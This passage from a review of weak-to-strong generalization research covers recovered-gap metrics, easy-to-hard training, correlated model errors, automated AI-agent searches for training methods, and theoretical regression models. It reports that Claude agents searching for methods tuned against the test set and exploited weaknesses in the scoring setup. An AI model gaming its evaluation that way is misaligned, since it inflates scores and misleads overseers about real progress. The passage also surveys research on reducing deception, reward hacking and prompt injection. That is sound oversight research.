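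The selective method trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, its own answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This raised PGR in every case, but more with the better supervisor, so PGR now falls on all three datasets as the gap widens. Accuracy, however, rose more with the weaker supervisor. On SciQ, the method added 5.4 points under GPT-2 and 2.5 under Qwen-1.8B, but the smaller gain raised PGR more because it is divided by a gap a third as wide.

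Lang and colleagues also tested the confidence loss. It raised PGR on SciQ to about 60% with either supervisor. On BoolQ, it raised PGR from 18% to 33% with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor but lowered it from 4% to −11% with GPT-2. A plausible reason is that GPT-2's labels had barely taught the student the task, so extra confidence only reinforced its wrong answers. OpenAI's largest gains from this loss came at its widest gaps, but here a wide gap made it harmful.

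Another way to deal with a poor supervisor is to use several. Liu and Alahi divided the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, among two, four or eight specialist models, all built on AlexNet. The student first learned from a generalist. Then, for each image, the specialist whose answer was closest to the student's supplied a new label. The student retrained on these labels, leaving out any that looked unreliable. Liu and Alahi then repeated the process with narrower specialists.

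If the choice of specialist had been perfect, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised label accuracy by more than 5 points. Using the student's guesses achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and the filtering, PGR rose by more than 15% over a single supervisor, and six specialists gave similar gains on a collection that mixes photographs, sketches and paintings. Part of the gain comes from better labels, since the specialists together know more than the generalist. Human experts also specialise, so people could copy the approach, but it offers little on questions that are beyond every expert.

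### Experiments that vary both sizes

Some later work changes supervisor and student together, but mostly reports measures other than PGR. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A 7B student improved more under a 7B supervisor than under a 1.5B one, in line with the vision result. A 7B student under a 3B supervisor also improved more than a 3B student under a 1.5B supervisor. This resembles OpenAI's upward trend on language tasks, but the supervisor was larger too, so the student's size may not be the cause. These improvements are also gains in alignment scores rather than PGR, so a larger gain could still be a smaller fraction of a larger gap.

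*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tests more combinations of model sizes using a related technique, distillation during pretraining, in which the student learns from a teacher's predicted probabilities as it learns to predict text. Smaller teachers improved students' accuracy on downstream tasks and their predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text. On text like the training data, larger students did poorly with smaller teachers, and every smaller teacher made the 8B student worse. The setup has no ceiling from which to calculate a recovered fraction. Still, the same students trained by the same teachers gained on one measure and lost on another, so the split between OpenAI's language and chess results may not be so odd.

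Training length complicates comparisons between students of different sizes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes training students of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on labels from a 70-million-parameter supervisor. With more passes through these labels, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. If larger students fit the labels faster, using the same number of passes for every size could make the larger ones copy the supervisor more, so the results could understate how much of the gap they can close.

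### Correct answers to easier questions

Supervisors can also be limited in what they are able to label at all. People may answer easy questions correctly and have nothing reliable to offer on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how well a model does on hard questions after learning only from easy ones. Their measure is the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

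SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three scores belong to the same model and come from hard test questions. "Easy" is its score after training on easy questions, "Hard" its score after training on hard ones, and "Unsupervised" its score with no training examples. ("Training" here includes putting solved questions in the prompt.)

SGR therefore measures improvement from the strong model's score before training, whereas PGR measures it from the weak supervisor's score. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because a strong model without any supervision can already be far better than a trained weak one. SGR is negative when training makes the student worse, a loss that PGR can miss, as it did on OpenAI's chess puzzles.

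With Llama-2 70B, SGR was usually between 70% and 100% on four sets of science, mathematics and trivia questions. To test the effect of model size, the team trained models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on high-school science questions and tested them on college ones. SGR was near 100% at all three sizes.

This is the most encouraging size trend among the 2024 results, but it covers less than it seems to. The student models grew, while the step in difficulty from high school to college stayed the same. In addition, the denominator measures the gain from training on hard questions rather than a capability gap, and that gain may well shrink as models improve.

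Results got worse when the team widened the difference in difficulty between training and test questions. With the training examples given in the prompt, SGR on the college questions was 74% after training on 8th-grade questions and 57% after training on 3rd-grade ones. The floor and ceiling are the same in both cases, so the shortfall from the ceiling grew by about two thirds. Recovering more than half of the gap with 3rd-grade questions is still impressive.

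All of these easy labels were correct, whereas weak labels contain errors, often with a pattern that a student can learn. A high SGR doesn't show whether a student would copy those errors. In one test, Hase and colleagues deliberately corrupted hard labels twice as often as easy ones. Easy data worked better for hard questions once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This favours having people label only what they understand, provided the real task is not too much harder.

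Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, combined both limitations. Their weak models learned from correct answers to easy questions, then labelled hard questions, with errors, for a stronger student. They trained several weak models in turn, each focused on its predecessors' mistakes, and pooled the predictions, which improved the student by up to 3.2%.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) dispute the optimistic reading of the easy-to-hard results. They ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed on them, split each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, and trained models on one level at a time. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, sometimes so much that the model did worse than with no training. The pattern was much the same for seven models with 1 to 14 billion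 parameters, so larger students did not generalise noticeably further.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hard". Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that these often have little to do with which questions are difficult for models, so a "hard" test set may contain many questions that are easy for a model. That is a good reason to doubt that training on easy questions teaches models to solve harder ones. For oversight, though, human difficulty is arguably the right measure, because people supply the labels and the case of interest is a question that the model can answer but the labeller can't.

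The two sets of results also have different baselines. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over no training and do not divide it by the gain from training at the tested level, so a small gain on the hardest questions could mean that easy data is a poor substitute for hard data, or that no data of this kind would have helped much. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, so further training may have had less to bring out than in the Llama-2 base models.

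### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

PGR varies widely between tasks even for a fixed pair of models, and OpenAI's researchers could not fully explain why. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed that PGR depends partly on how much the supervisor's errors differ from the student's, because a student can learn little from a supervisor that fails on the same questions.

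Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore used a chance-adjusted score:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The formula has the same form as a recovered fraction, with chance agreement as the floor and perfect agreement as the ceiling.

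They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss throughout. The more alike the two models were before training, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is much better than the untrained student at a task also tends to differ from it. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which means similarity has a modest effect, accounting for about 12% of the remaining variation.

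This similarity appears to be growing. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared each with models in its group from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from two public leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models, and also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers. Among the 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

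If this continues, models will add less and less when they supervise slightly more capable successors. That would weaken plans that rely on a chain of models, each training the next. The implication for a fixed supervisor and an improving student is less clear, because Goel and colleagues compare models of similar ability.

In Kim and colleagues' regression on 349 models, the fitted effect of one model's accuracy on shared errors depends on the other model's accuracy. When the other model has average accuracy, making the first more accurate increases the errors they share. When the other model is one standard deviation below average, the effect is slightly negative. In the collection of 71 models, the effect stays positive until the other model is about two standard deviations below average. A student far enough ahead of its supervisor might therefore start to share fewer of its errors, but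 this is speculative because it relies on a straight-line fit.

*CritICL* (2026) keeps the student fixed and compares rankings of the kinds of failure that small and large models are prone to. For a 72B Qwen model, the rank correlation rose from 0.79 with a 1.5B model from the same family to 0.84 with a 7B one, and Llama models showed a similar rise. Correlations across the two families were only about 0.45, so family appears to matter more than size here. This complicates the table above, because Qwen-1.8B is from the same family as its student and GPT-2 is not. Shared errors may have lowered PGR at the narrow gap and made the wide gap look better by comparison.

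None of this directly predicts PGR. Goel and colleagues predicted the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, which is a different quantity. On OpenAI's language tasks, larger supervisors produced higher PGRs even though their errors were presumably more like their students', so better labels seem to have outweighed any loss of variety between supervisor and student. It would be more useful to know whether models are coming to share human errors. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made more humanlike mistakes. If language models do the same, they would be less likely to correct a human supervisor's errors, and PGR under human supervision would be lower.

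### Why PGR can exceed 100%

Shi and colleagues reported several PGRs above 100% in mathematics. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise the 70B base model, and also tested a similar pair of DeepSeek models.

The method has two stages. In the first, the weak model answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning, and the strong model trains only on questions where those answers mostly agree. This removes many wrong labels but also many of the hard questions. In the second, the trained strong model answers the discarded questions, and those it answers consistently go back into the training set with its answers as labels. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on the combined set.

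For the Llama pair on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.4%. Plain training reached 75.2%, a PGR of 7%. The first stage raised the PGR to 99%, and the second raised it to 121%, with a final score of 81.5%.

The ceiling comes from training on reference solutions, and other ways of training may do better. The weak supervisor had already been through Meta's full training as an assistant, which the 70B base model had not, so the student may have learned something from the supervisor's written reasoning that the reference solutions lacked. The reasoning clearly mattered, because when Shi and colleagues trained the student on bare answers to GSM8K, it did worse than its supervisor.

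Noise also contributes. A PGR of 121% on a gap of 5.6 points puts the student 1.1 points above the ceiling, which is about one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The two-stage method's highest PGR was 127%, for the DeepSeek pair on 500 harder problems, but the same model's PGR was 107% on 5,000 problems. Some decline was to be expected because the 127% was the best result from several settings on the smaller test.

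A supervisor may also be right on questions that its student gets wrong. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, supervisors averaged 79.2%, students trained on their labels 82.5%, and students trained on correct labels 86.3%. The usual PGR from these averages is 46%. But the supervisors were right on about 3% of questions that the correctly trained students got wrong, and the weakly trained students got 42% of those questions right. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed a higher ceiling of 89.2%, which counts every question that either the supervisor or the correctly trained student answers correctly. Against that ceiling, PGR is 33% and the shortfall is 6.7 points instead of 3.8. The fraction is 66% if the ceiling is the usual one and the floor is the student's own starting accuracy of 75.1%, as in SGR.

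Underestimating the ceiling inflates PGR, which could distort trends as well as single results. If standard training on correct labels brings out a smaller share of a model's ability as models grow, PGR will rise with model size even if supervision gets no better.

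## Anthropic's automated researchers and the transfer of a 0.97 score to larger models

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues used AI agents to search for better weak-to-strong methods, and PGR on one pair of small open models rose from 0.23 to 0.97. There have been few tests of whether a method found on small models scores as well on larger ones, and the results are mixed.

### Five days of automated search

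The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an older model with half a billion. Both are small enough that a training run takes under two hours. In the main task, the model reads two replies to a user and picks the one people preferred. This resembles OpenAI's reward-modelling task, which had the lowest PGRs of 2023.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The first simply trained the strong model on the weak labels, and the second used only the labels the supervisor was confident about. The third used the strong model's own untrained predictions, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. The best method scored 0.23.

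Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and shared its findings and code with the others. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. A second team without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times as high as the humans.

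A PGR of 0.97 leaves 3% of the gap unrecovered. The supervisor scored above 50% on a two-way choice, so the gap was under 50 percentage points and the unrecovered part was under 1.5 points.

The comparison with people is uneven, though. Two people could have put in only 336 hours, even working around the clock, and they were tuning known methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also tune against the test set because they had unlimited scoring, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. They exploited weaknesses in the scoring setup too, and a score that a search optimizes can rise without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure.

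One of the simpler methods makes me-too explanations hard to rule out.

The method trains the student on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68. One of the human baselines already used confident labels, so either the second phase matters a great deal or much of the gain came from longer tuning against the test score.

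### How two of the methods work

EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as a noisy channel that carries the right answer but sometimes flips it. It estimates how often the flips happen and corrects for them, starting from the strong model's own predictions.

The method first asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Each answer gives a margin, log P(A) − log P(B). The method combines these margins into a prior, π, the probability that reply A is better before taking the weak label into account.

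The method then estimates two rates for each question. Let t be the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and u the chance that it picks A when B is better. Both depend on features of the question, including the supervisor's confidence and how much the strong model's margins vary between wordings. There are no correct labels to fit these rates to, so the method picks the ones that make the observed weak labels most probable:

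P(weak label is A) = t · π + u · (1 − π)

Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the label. If the supervisor picked B:

P(A is better) = (1 − t) · π / [(1 − t) · π + (1 − u) · (1 − π)]

Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor picks B. With an unreliable supervisor (t = 0.7, u = 0.4), the corrected label still favours A, with a probability of 0.67. With a reliable one (t = 0.95, u = 0.05), the probability of A drops to 0.17, so the label favours B. The student trains on these corrected labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and it runs this loop twice.

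OpenAI's confidence loss also let the student's predictions override the weak labels, but it gave those predictions the same weight on every question. Here the weight depends on how reliable the label seems. However, the correction needs a strong model that favors one answer. If π is 0.5, the corrected label always favors the same answer as the weak label (as long as t is greater than u), and the student learns from little more than a softened copy of the weak labels.

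Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relies even less on the supervisor. It searches the strong model's internal activations for a direction that flips when the two replies swap places, as a real preference should. Finding this direction takes no labels. The method uses the weak labels to decide which end means "better", choosing the end that agrees with most of them. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the direction and the weak label agree.

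Next, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent. If the student gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, its answers are perfectly consistent and it scores 0.8. If it gives 0.9 and 0.6, its answers partly conflict and it scores 0.4. The final answer combines 16 students trained this way.

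Both methods get much of their accuracy from knowledge already in the strong model. Their PGR may therefore depend less on the supervisor's quality than PGR under plain training does, and more on how easily that knowledge can be elicited. If so, their PGR would hold up better when the supervisor is much weaker than the student, provided that larger models make confident predictions on the task.

### Transfer to new tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

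The chat score already reflects performance on some unfamiliar data, because part of the test set came from two benchmarks that supplied no training examples. For a harder test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, where the model judges whether a solution is correct. They allowed new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods themselves.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best method closed 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other method closed 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method relying heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which are much weaker on code than on mathematics. Even with the best method, the unrecovered share of the gap rose from 3% on chat to 53% on code, although neither model changed.

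The only test at production scale used Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's own training infrastructure and data about which replies people found helpful. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the full write-up it was EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, and not the method that scored 0.97. EM Posterior's best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues give no floor or ceiling for this test, so the gain can't be converted into a PGR.

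Their explanation fits the formula above. When they asked Sonnet 4 to choose between two replies, its margins were too weak to correct many labels, so the prior added little. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they tried only a forced choice of a single token, A or B. Letting the model reason before it chose might plausibly have produced clearer preferences, but this is untested.

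Wen and colleagues warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were found on. Small models also bias the search. Reinforcement learning and learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. A method that needs good untrained predictions may likewise work on a large model and fail on a small one. A PGR from a search on one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to the PGR that the same method or amount of searching would reach at another scale.

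### Safety headroom and its fixed ceiling

In August 2026, Yueh-Han and colleagues applied automated search to ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). No weak model supplied labels, so this was no longer weak-to-strong training. The rules also barred the agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, from using a stronger model's output as training data. About three quarters of the methods trained the model partly on text it had generated itself.

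The score, "safety headroom closed", is the closed fraction described earlier, combined across three to five benchmarks for each failure. It measures how far a method moves the model from its score before safety training towards a perfect score, whereas PGR's ceiling is the score achieved by training on correct labels. Suppose a model starts at 0.50, a method brings it to 0.80, and ideal training data would have brought it to 0.85. The method closed 86% of the gap to the ideal-training score, but only 60% of the gap to a perfect score. No method can exceed a perfect score, but using it as the ceiling also penalizes a method for failures that no available training could fix.

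The table gives the best result for each failure on the model the agents worked with, and lists the larger model on which the researchers later tried the method.

| Failure | Original model | Headroom closed | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
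| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |

These percentages come from the benchmarks the agents were optimising. To see how much that matters, Yueh-Han and colleagues ran one search for a method to reduce prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), using a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark and 69% on a held-out test. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed −12% and 2%.

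The methods that improved safety also lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The original paper described capability as preserved, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) changed this to "largely preserving" in the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

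### The deception method on a model 4.5 times larger

The best deception method trains a model to stick to its beliefs under pressure. It first collects the model's answers to neutral questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt includes a bribe or other pressure. Other training examples plant a statement for the model to continue, in pairs that differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model learns to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything.

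On Gemma-2-2B this closed 82% of the headroom. Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, though each run's figure is the best of many attempts. Six proposals from human researchers, who had no chance to refine their ideas, averaged 20%.

The method also made Gemma-2-2B more honest in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result from 1 (safest) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the deception rating fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the distance to the safest rating, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two measures agree much more closely for prompt injection, where the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the distance, compared with 79% on the benchmarks.

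Yueh-Han and colleagues then ran the deception method on Gemma-2-9B, which has 4.5 times as many parameters. The trained model was again less deceptive than the untrained one on DeceptionBench, a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the Petri results were in the same direction. But the paper shows the larger model's scores only as bars on a chart and gives no figure for headroom closed. The 82% therefore applies only to the smaller model, and we can't tell from this test whether the fraction rose, held or fell with the larger one.

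The methods for the other nine failures also kept their gains on larger models, including four cases where the larger model came from a different family, so the methods are unlikely to work only because of a quirk of one model. DeceptionBench and its counterparts are not entirely independent tests, because the researchers had used them, but not Petri, to choose among the leading methods.

The test on Gemma-2-9B succeeded and the one on Sonnet 4 failed, but the two tests differed in too many ways for scale to be the obvious reason. The Sonnet test changed the data and the training infrastructure along with the model. The Gemma test kept the same model family and benchmarks, and it increased model size by a factor of 4.5, which is small compared with the range of sizes among OpenAI's 2023 models. More importantly, no supervisor fell behind in the Gemma test. The method takes its training answers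 from the model being trained, so a more capable model also provides better answers to train on. A fixed human supervisor would not improve with the model.

Wen and colleagues report the 0.97 method's PGR for only one pair of models. On that pair, it closed almost all of a gap of which earlier methods had closed less than a quarter. The result doesn't show how PGR changes with a larger student or a weaker supervisor.

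### Searching on larger models directly

If methods don't transfer reliably, developers can run the search on the model they care about. Yueh-Han and colleagues ran week-long searches on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with twelve agents per model working on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the 32B model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the 72B model. If a rating of 1 counts as closing the whole gap, the searches closed about 25% and 40% of it, leaving 3.9 and 3.3 points.

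Here the larger model had a slightly wider gap but closed a higher fraction of it, leaving a smaller shortfall. But the models come from different developers, and Yueh-Han and colleagues caution against comparing the models' scores directly. The fraction closed also depends on the limits set on side effects. On the researchers' combined safety measure, the best accepted version of the 32B model closed 22% of the gap, while a rejected version closed 48%, partly by refusing more harmless requests.

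The most realistic of these experiments used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best result, from about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. With the released model as the ceiling instead of a perfect score, the fraction is roughly 90%. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was optimising for the same audit that produced these scores. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly behind the model it was improving (156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability), so the experiment provides little evidence about supervisors that are far behind.

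## What mathematical models of weak-to-strong training predict

Theorists have studied weak-to-strong training in models simple enough to solve. Most are regression problems, where the task is to predict a number and the error is the average squared distance from the correct one. Write e_W for the supervisor's error, e_S for the student's, and e_C for the error the student would have after training on correct labels. Lower is better, so the recovered fraction becomes:

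f = (e_W − e_S) / (e_W − e_C)

If the ceiling error e_C is zero, f is 1 − e_S/e_W and the shortfall is simply e_S.

In all of these models, the student outperforms its supervisor because something stops it from copying every error in the labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, earlier theories gave the student greater capacity, different regularization (a penalty that keeps it from fitting the labels too closely) or early stopping of its training. The paper removes all three. Its supervisor and student are the same kind of linear regression, and the student trains to convergence with no penalty, so the only remaining limit is the number of examples the supervisor labels. Those examples span a limited set of directions, which can hold more of the supervisor's signal than of its noise, or the reverse, depending on the number of examples.

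What blocks the copying differs between models, and so does the predicted trend in f.

### The misfit inequality

The student's gain can be tied directly to its disagreement with the supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat each model as a fixed representation, which turns an input into a list of features, with a simple trainable function on top. Their main theorem is:

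student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.07, the student's error is at most 0.03.

The theorem has four conditions:

- Error means squared error.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, so a weighted average of any two is also available. Linear functions of fixed features satisfy this.
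- One of those functions matches the true target exactly.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's predictions over the whole data distribution, not just a sample.

The supervisor's own function can be anything.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the root of the average squared difference between two functions as the distance between them. The student is the point in its set nearest to the supervisor, and the target is also in the set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the target must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving towards the target. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to target is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality rearranged.

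For linear functions the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the inequality becomes an equality. The ceiling error is zero because the target is in the set. Therefore:

f = misfit / supervisor's error

In this model, the recovered fraction is the share of the supervisor's squared error that the student's features cannot express. A worse supervisor can raise or lower this fraction, depending on whether the student's features can express the extra errors.

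A larger student that has all of a smaller student's features and some more can fit the supervisor at least as closely, so the misfit and f both shrink or stay the same. If the new features let it reproduce the supervisor's function completely, f is zero. Extra expressive power helps only while the student cannot yet represent the target. Similarly, Charikar and colleagues found in their experiments that a less expressive model learned the better representation when there were few samples, and they argue that it should count as the strong model.

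A second theorem does not assume an exact match or unlimited data, but its bound has extra error terms. If the student's best function misses the target by ε, one term is of order √ε. Another shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. These terms can outweigh the guaranteed gain. With ε at 0.01, √ε is 0.1, as large as the supervisor's whole error in the example above. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the measured gains came close to the misfit, which is better than the bound guarantees.

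### How differences between the models remove noise

The misfit inequality takes the supervisor's errors as given. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) study the source of those errors in a setting where both models could do the task well and most of the error comes from noise in the labels used to train the supervisor.

They start from evidence that fine-tuning a large model effectively uses only a small number of directions among its features, its intrinsic dimension. Let the supervisor use d_w directions and the student d_s, and let d_o measure the overlap between the two sets. The supervisor learns from n noisy true labels, then labels N new examples for the student. Both models use linear regression with no penalty. If the supervisor's features follow a Gaussian distribution, n exceeds d_w + 1 and the noise has variance σ², then:

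variance of student = σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_o)]

The variance is the part of the error that comes from noise. Where the directions overlap, the student inherits all of the supervisor's noise, however many examples the supervisor labels. Elsewhere, the supervisor's mistakes act as random noise in the student's training labels and average out as N grows.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. A student might look at the logo and a supervisor at the shape of the body. The supervisor's mistakes about shapes have little to do with logos, so a student that learns from logos can't easily reproduce them.

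For PGR, the result is a lower bound:

PGR ≥ 1 − n/(n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_w − d_o) × d_s/N] / d_w − (n/d_w) × ρ/σ²

Here ρ is the combined approximation error, the error the models would still have even with unlimited clean data. The analysis assumes ρ is small compared with the noise.

The synthetic experiments used 200 directions for the supervisor and 100 for the student. With an overlap of 10, plenty of true labels and negligible approximation error, the bound rises from about 0.86 when the supervisor labels 1,000 examples to about 0.95 when it labels an unlimited number. With an overlap of 90, the bound rises only from about 0.50 to about 0.55.

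Training the supervisor on more true labels can lower the bound on the gap-closed fraction even as the guarantee on the student's error improves. With 1,000 weak labels, an overlap of 10 and an approximation error of 4% of the noise variance σ², the bound peaks at 0.66 with about 580 true labels and falls to 0.44 with 2,000. Over the same range, the guaranteed limit on the student's error roughly halves, from 0.116σ² to 0.056σ². The bound falls because the better-trained supervisor has already removed much of the noise that the student would otherwise have removed, which leaves a smaller gap to recover.

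The same pattern appeared on photographs when Dong and colleagues trained CLIP, a vision model, to estimate people's ages from labels supplied by five smaller or older networks. PGR was higher when the models' features overlapped less and lower when the supervisor had more true labels. Adding noise to the true labels raised PGR.

The cited earlier work suggests that larger models need fewer directions for a task. If so, f should rise with the student's size under a fixed supervisor, because the overlap cannot exceed the student's own number of directions. Adding features had the opposite effect in the misfit example. Models' mistakes also become more similar as the models become more capable, which could lower f.

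### When the student gets a better scaling exponent

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether weak-to-strong training can make error shrink at a faster rate, which would be a stronger result than a fixed percentage improvement. The models are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer. Training adjusts only the output weights and penalizes large ones.

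Component k of the data has variance k^(−α), with α above 1, so later components are weaker. Its coefficient in the target is k^(−(1+2αr)/2), with r above 0. A larger r means the target depends less on the weaker components. The numbers of features and student labels and the penalty sizes all scale as powers of n, the number of true labels.

Roughly speaking, the supervisor fits n^a of these components and the student n^b. With a constant noise level, a supervisor that fits too many components has an error dominated by noise, which scales as n^(−(1−a)). The student then achieves a better exponent if and only if all of the following hold, where it has n^c labels and n^p features:

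- b < a and b < c
- b > (1 − a) / (2α × min(r, 1))
- (2α × min(r, 1/2) − 1) × b + p > 1 − a

The student must fit fewer components than its supervisor but enough to capture the target, and it needs enough labels and features to do so.

For example, when α = 2 and r = 1/2, the error of a supervisor with a = 3/4 scales as n^(−1/4). The error of a well-tuned student with b = 1/3 and enough labels and features scales as n^(−2/3), the best exponent possible here. If we ignore constants and take the ceiling error as zero, 10,000 true labels give a supervisor error of 0.10 and a student error of 0.002, so f is 0.98. With a million true labels, f is 0.997.

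If the supervisor overfits more, with a = 0.9, its error at 10,000 labels rises to 0.40. The student's exponent doesn't change as long as the student gets enough labels, so f rises to 0.995. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, the supervisor's error did not fall with more data, while the best student's error fell at the optimal rate. In that case, f would approach 1 as the amount of data grew.

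Besides noise, a student can reduce the error that comes from which random features a supervisor with few of them happened to draw, called bias in the paper. If r is above 1/2, a student with more features can sometimes improve the exponent by reducing this bias, even when the supervisor's training labels were perfect. The student must still fit fewer components than the supervisor.

But neither mechanism improves on a supervisor that is already well tuned. The best exponent is the same for both models, 2αs/(1 + 2αs), where s is the smaller of r and 1. The high fractions above therefore depend on a badly trained supervisor. Concerns about human oversight involve a different case, in which the supervisor does its best but isn't capable enough.

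### When the student's error is the square of the supervisor's

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies that case. The supervisor is also a random-feature network, but it trains optimally on unlimited correct data, so only its number of neurons limits it. The student has infinitely many neurons. It starts from zero, trains on the supervisor's predictions and stops at a chosen time.

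The student learns strong components of the data quickly and weak ones slowly. The supervisor's errors lie mostly in components near the edge of what it can represent, and the student learns these late. If training stops after the student has learned the target but before it learns those components, the student outperforms its supervisor. Without early stopping, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error.

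If the target has an average square of 1, the first theorem puts a limit on the gain at every stopping time:

e_S ≥ e_W²

This holds for any activation function, data distribution and target for which the paper's "deterministic equivalents" exist. These formulas replace a random network's error with its typical value. If the ceiling error is zero, f can therefore be at most 1 − e_W.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the student reaches this limit, up to a constant factor. The data and the first-layer weights are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the activation is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The target is a single spherical harmonic, roughly the sphere's version of a pure tone, whose degree k is higher when the pattern varies more rapidly. (For ReLU, k must be 1 or an even number.) The supervisor has d^α neurons, and the student stops at time

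T = [log(d^α) + log(1/e_W)] / σ_k²

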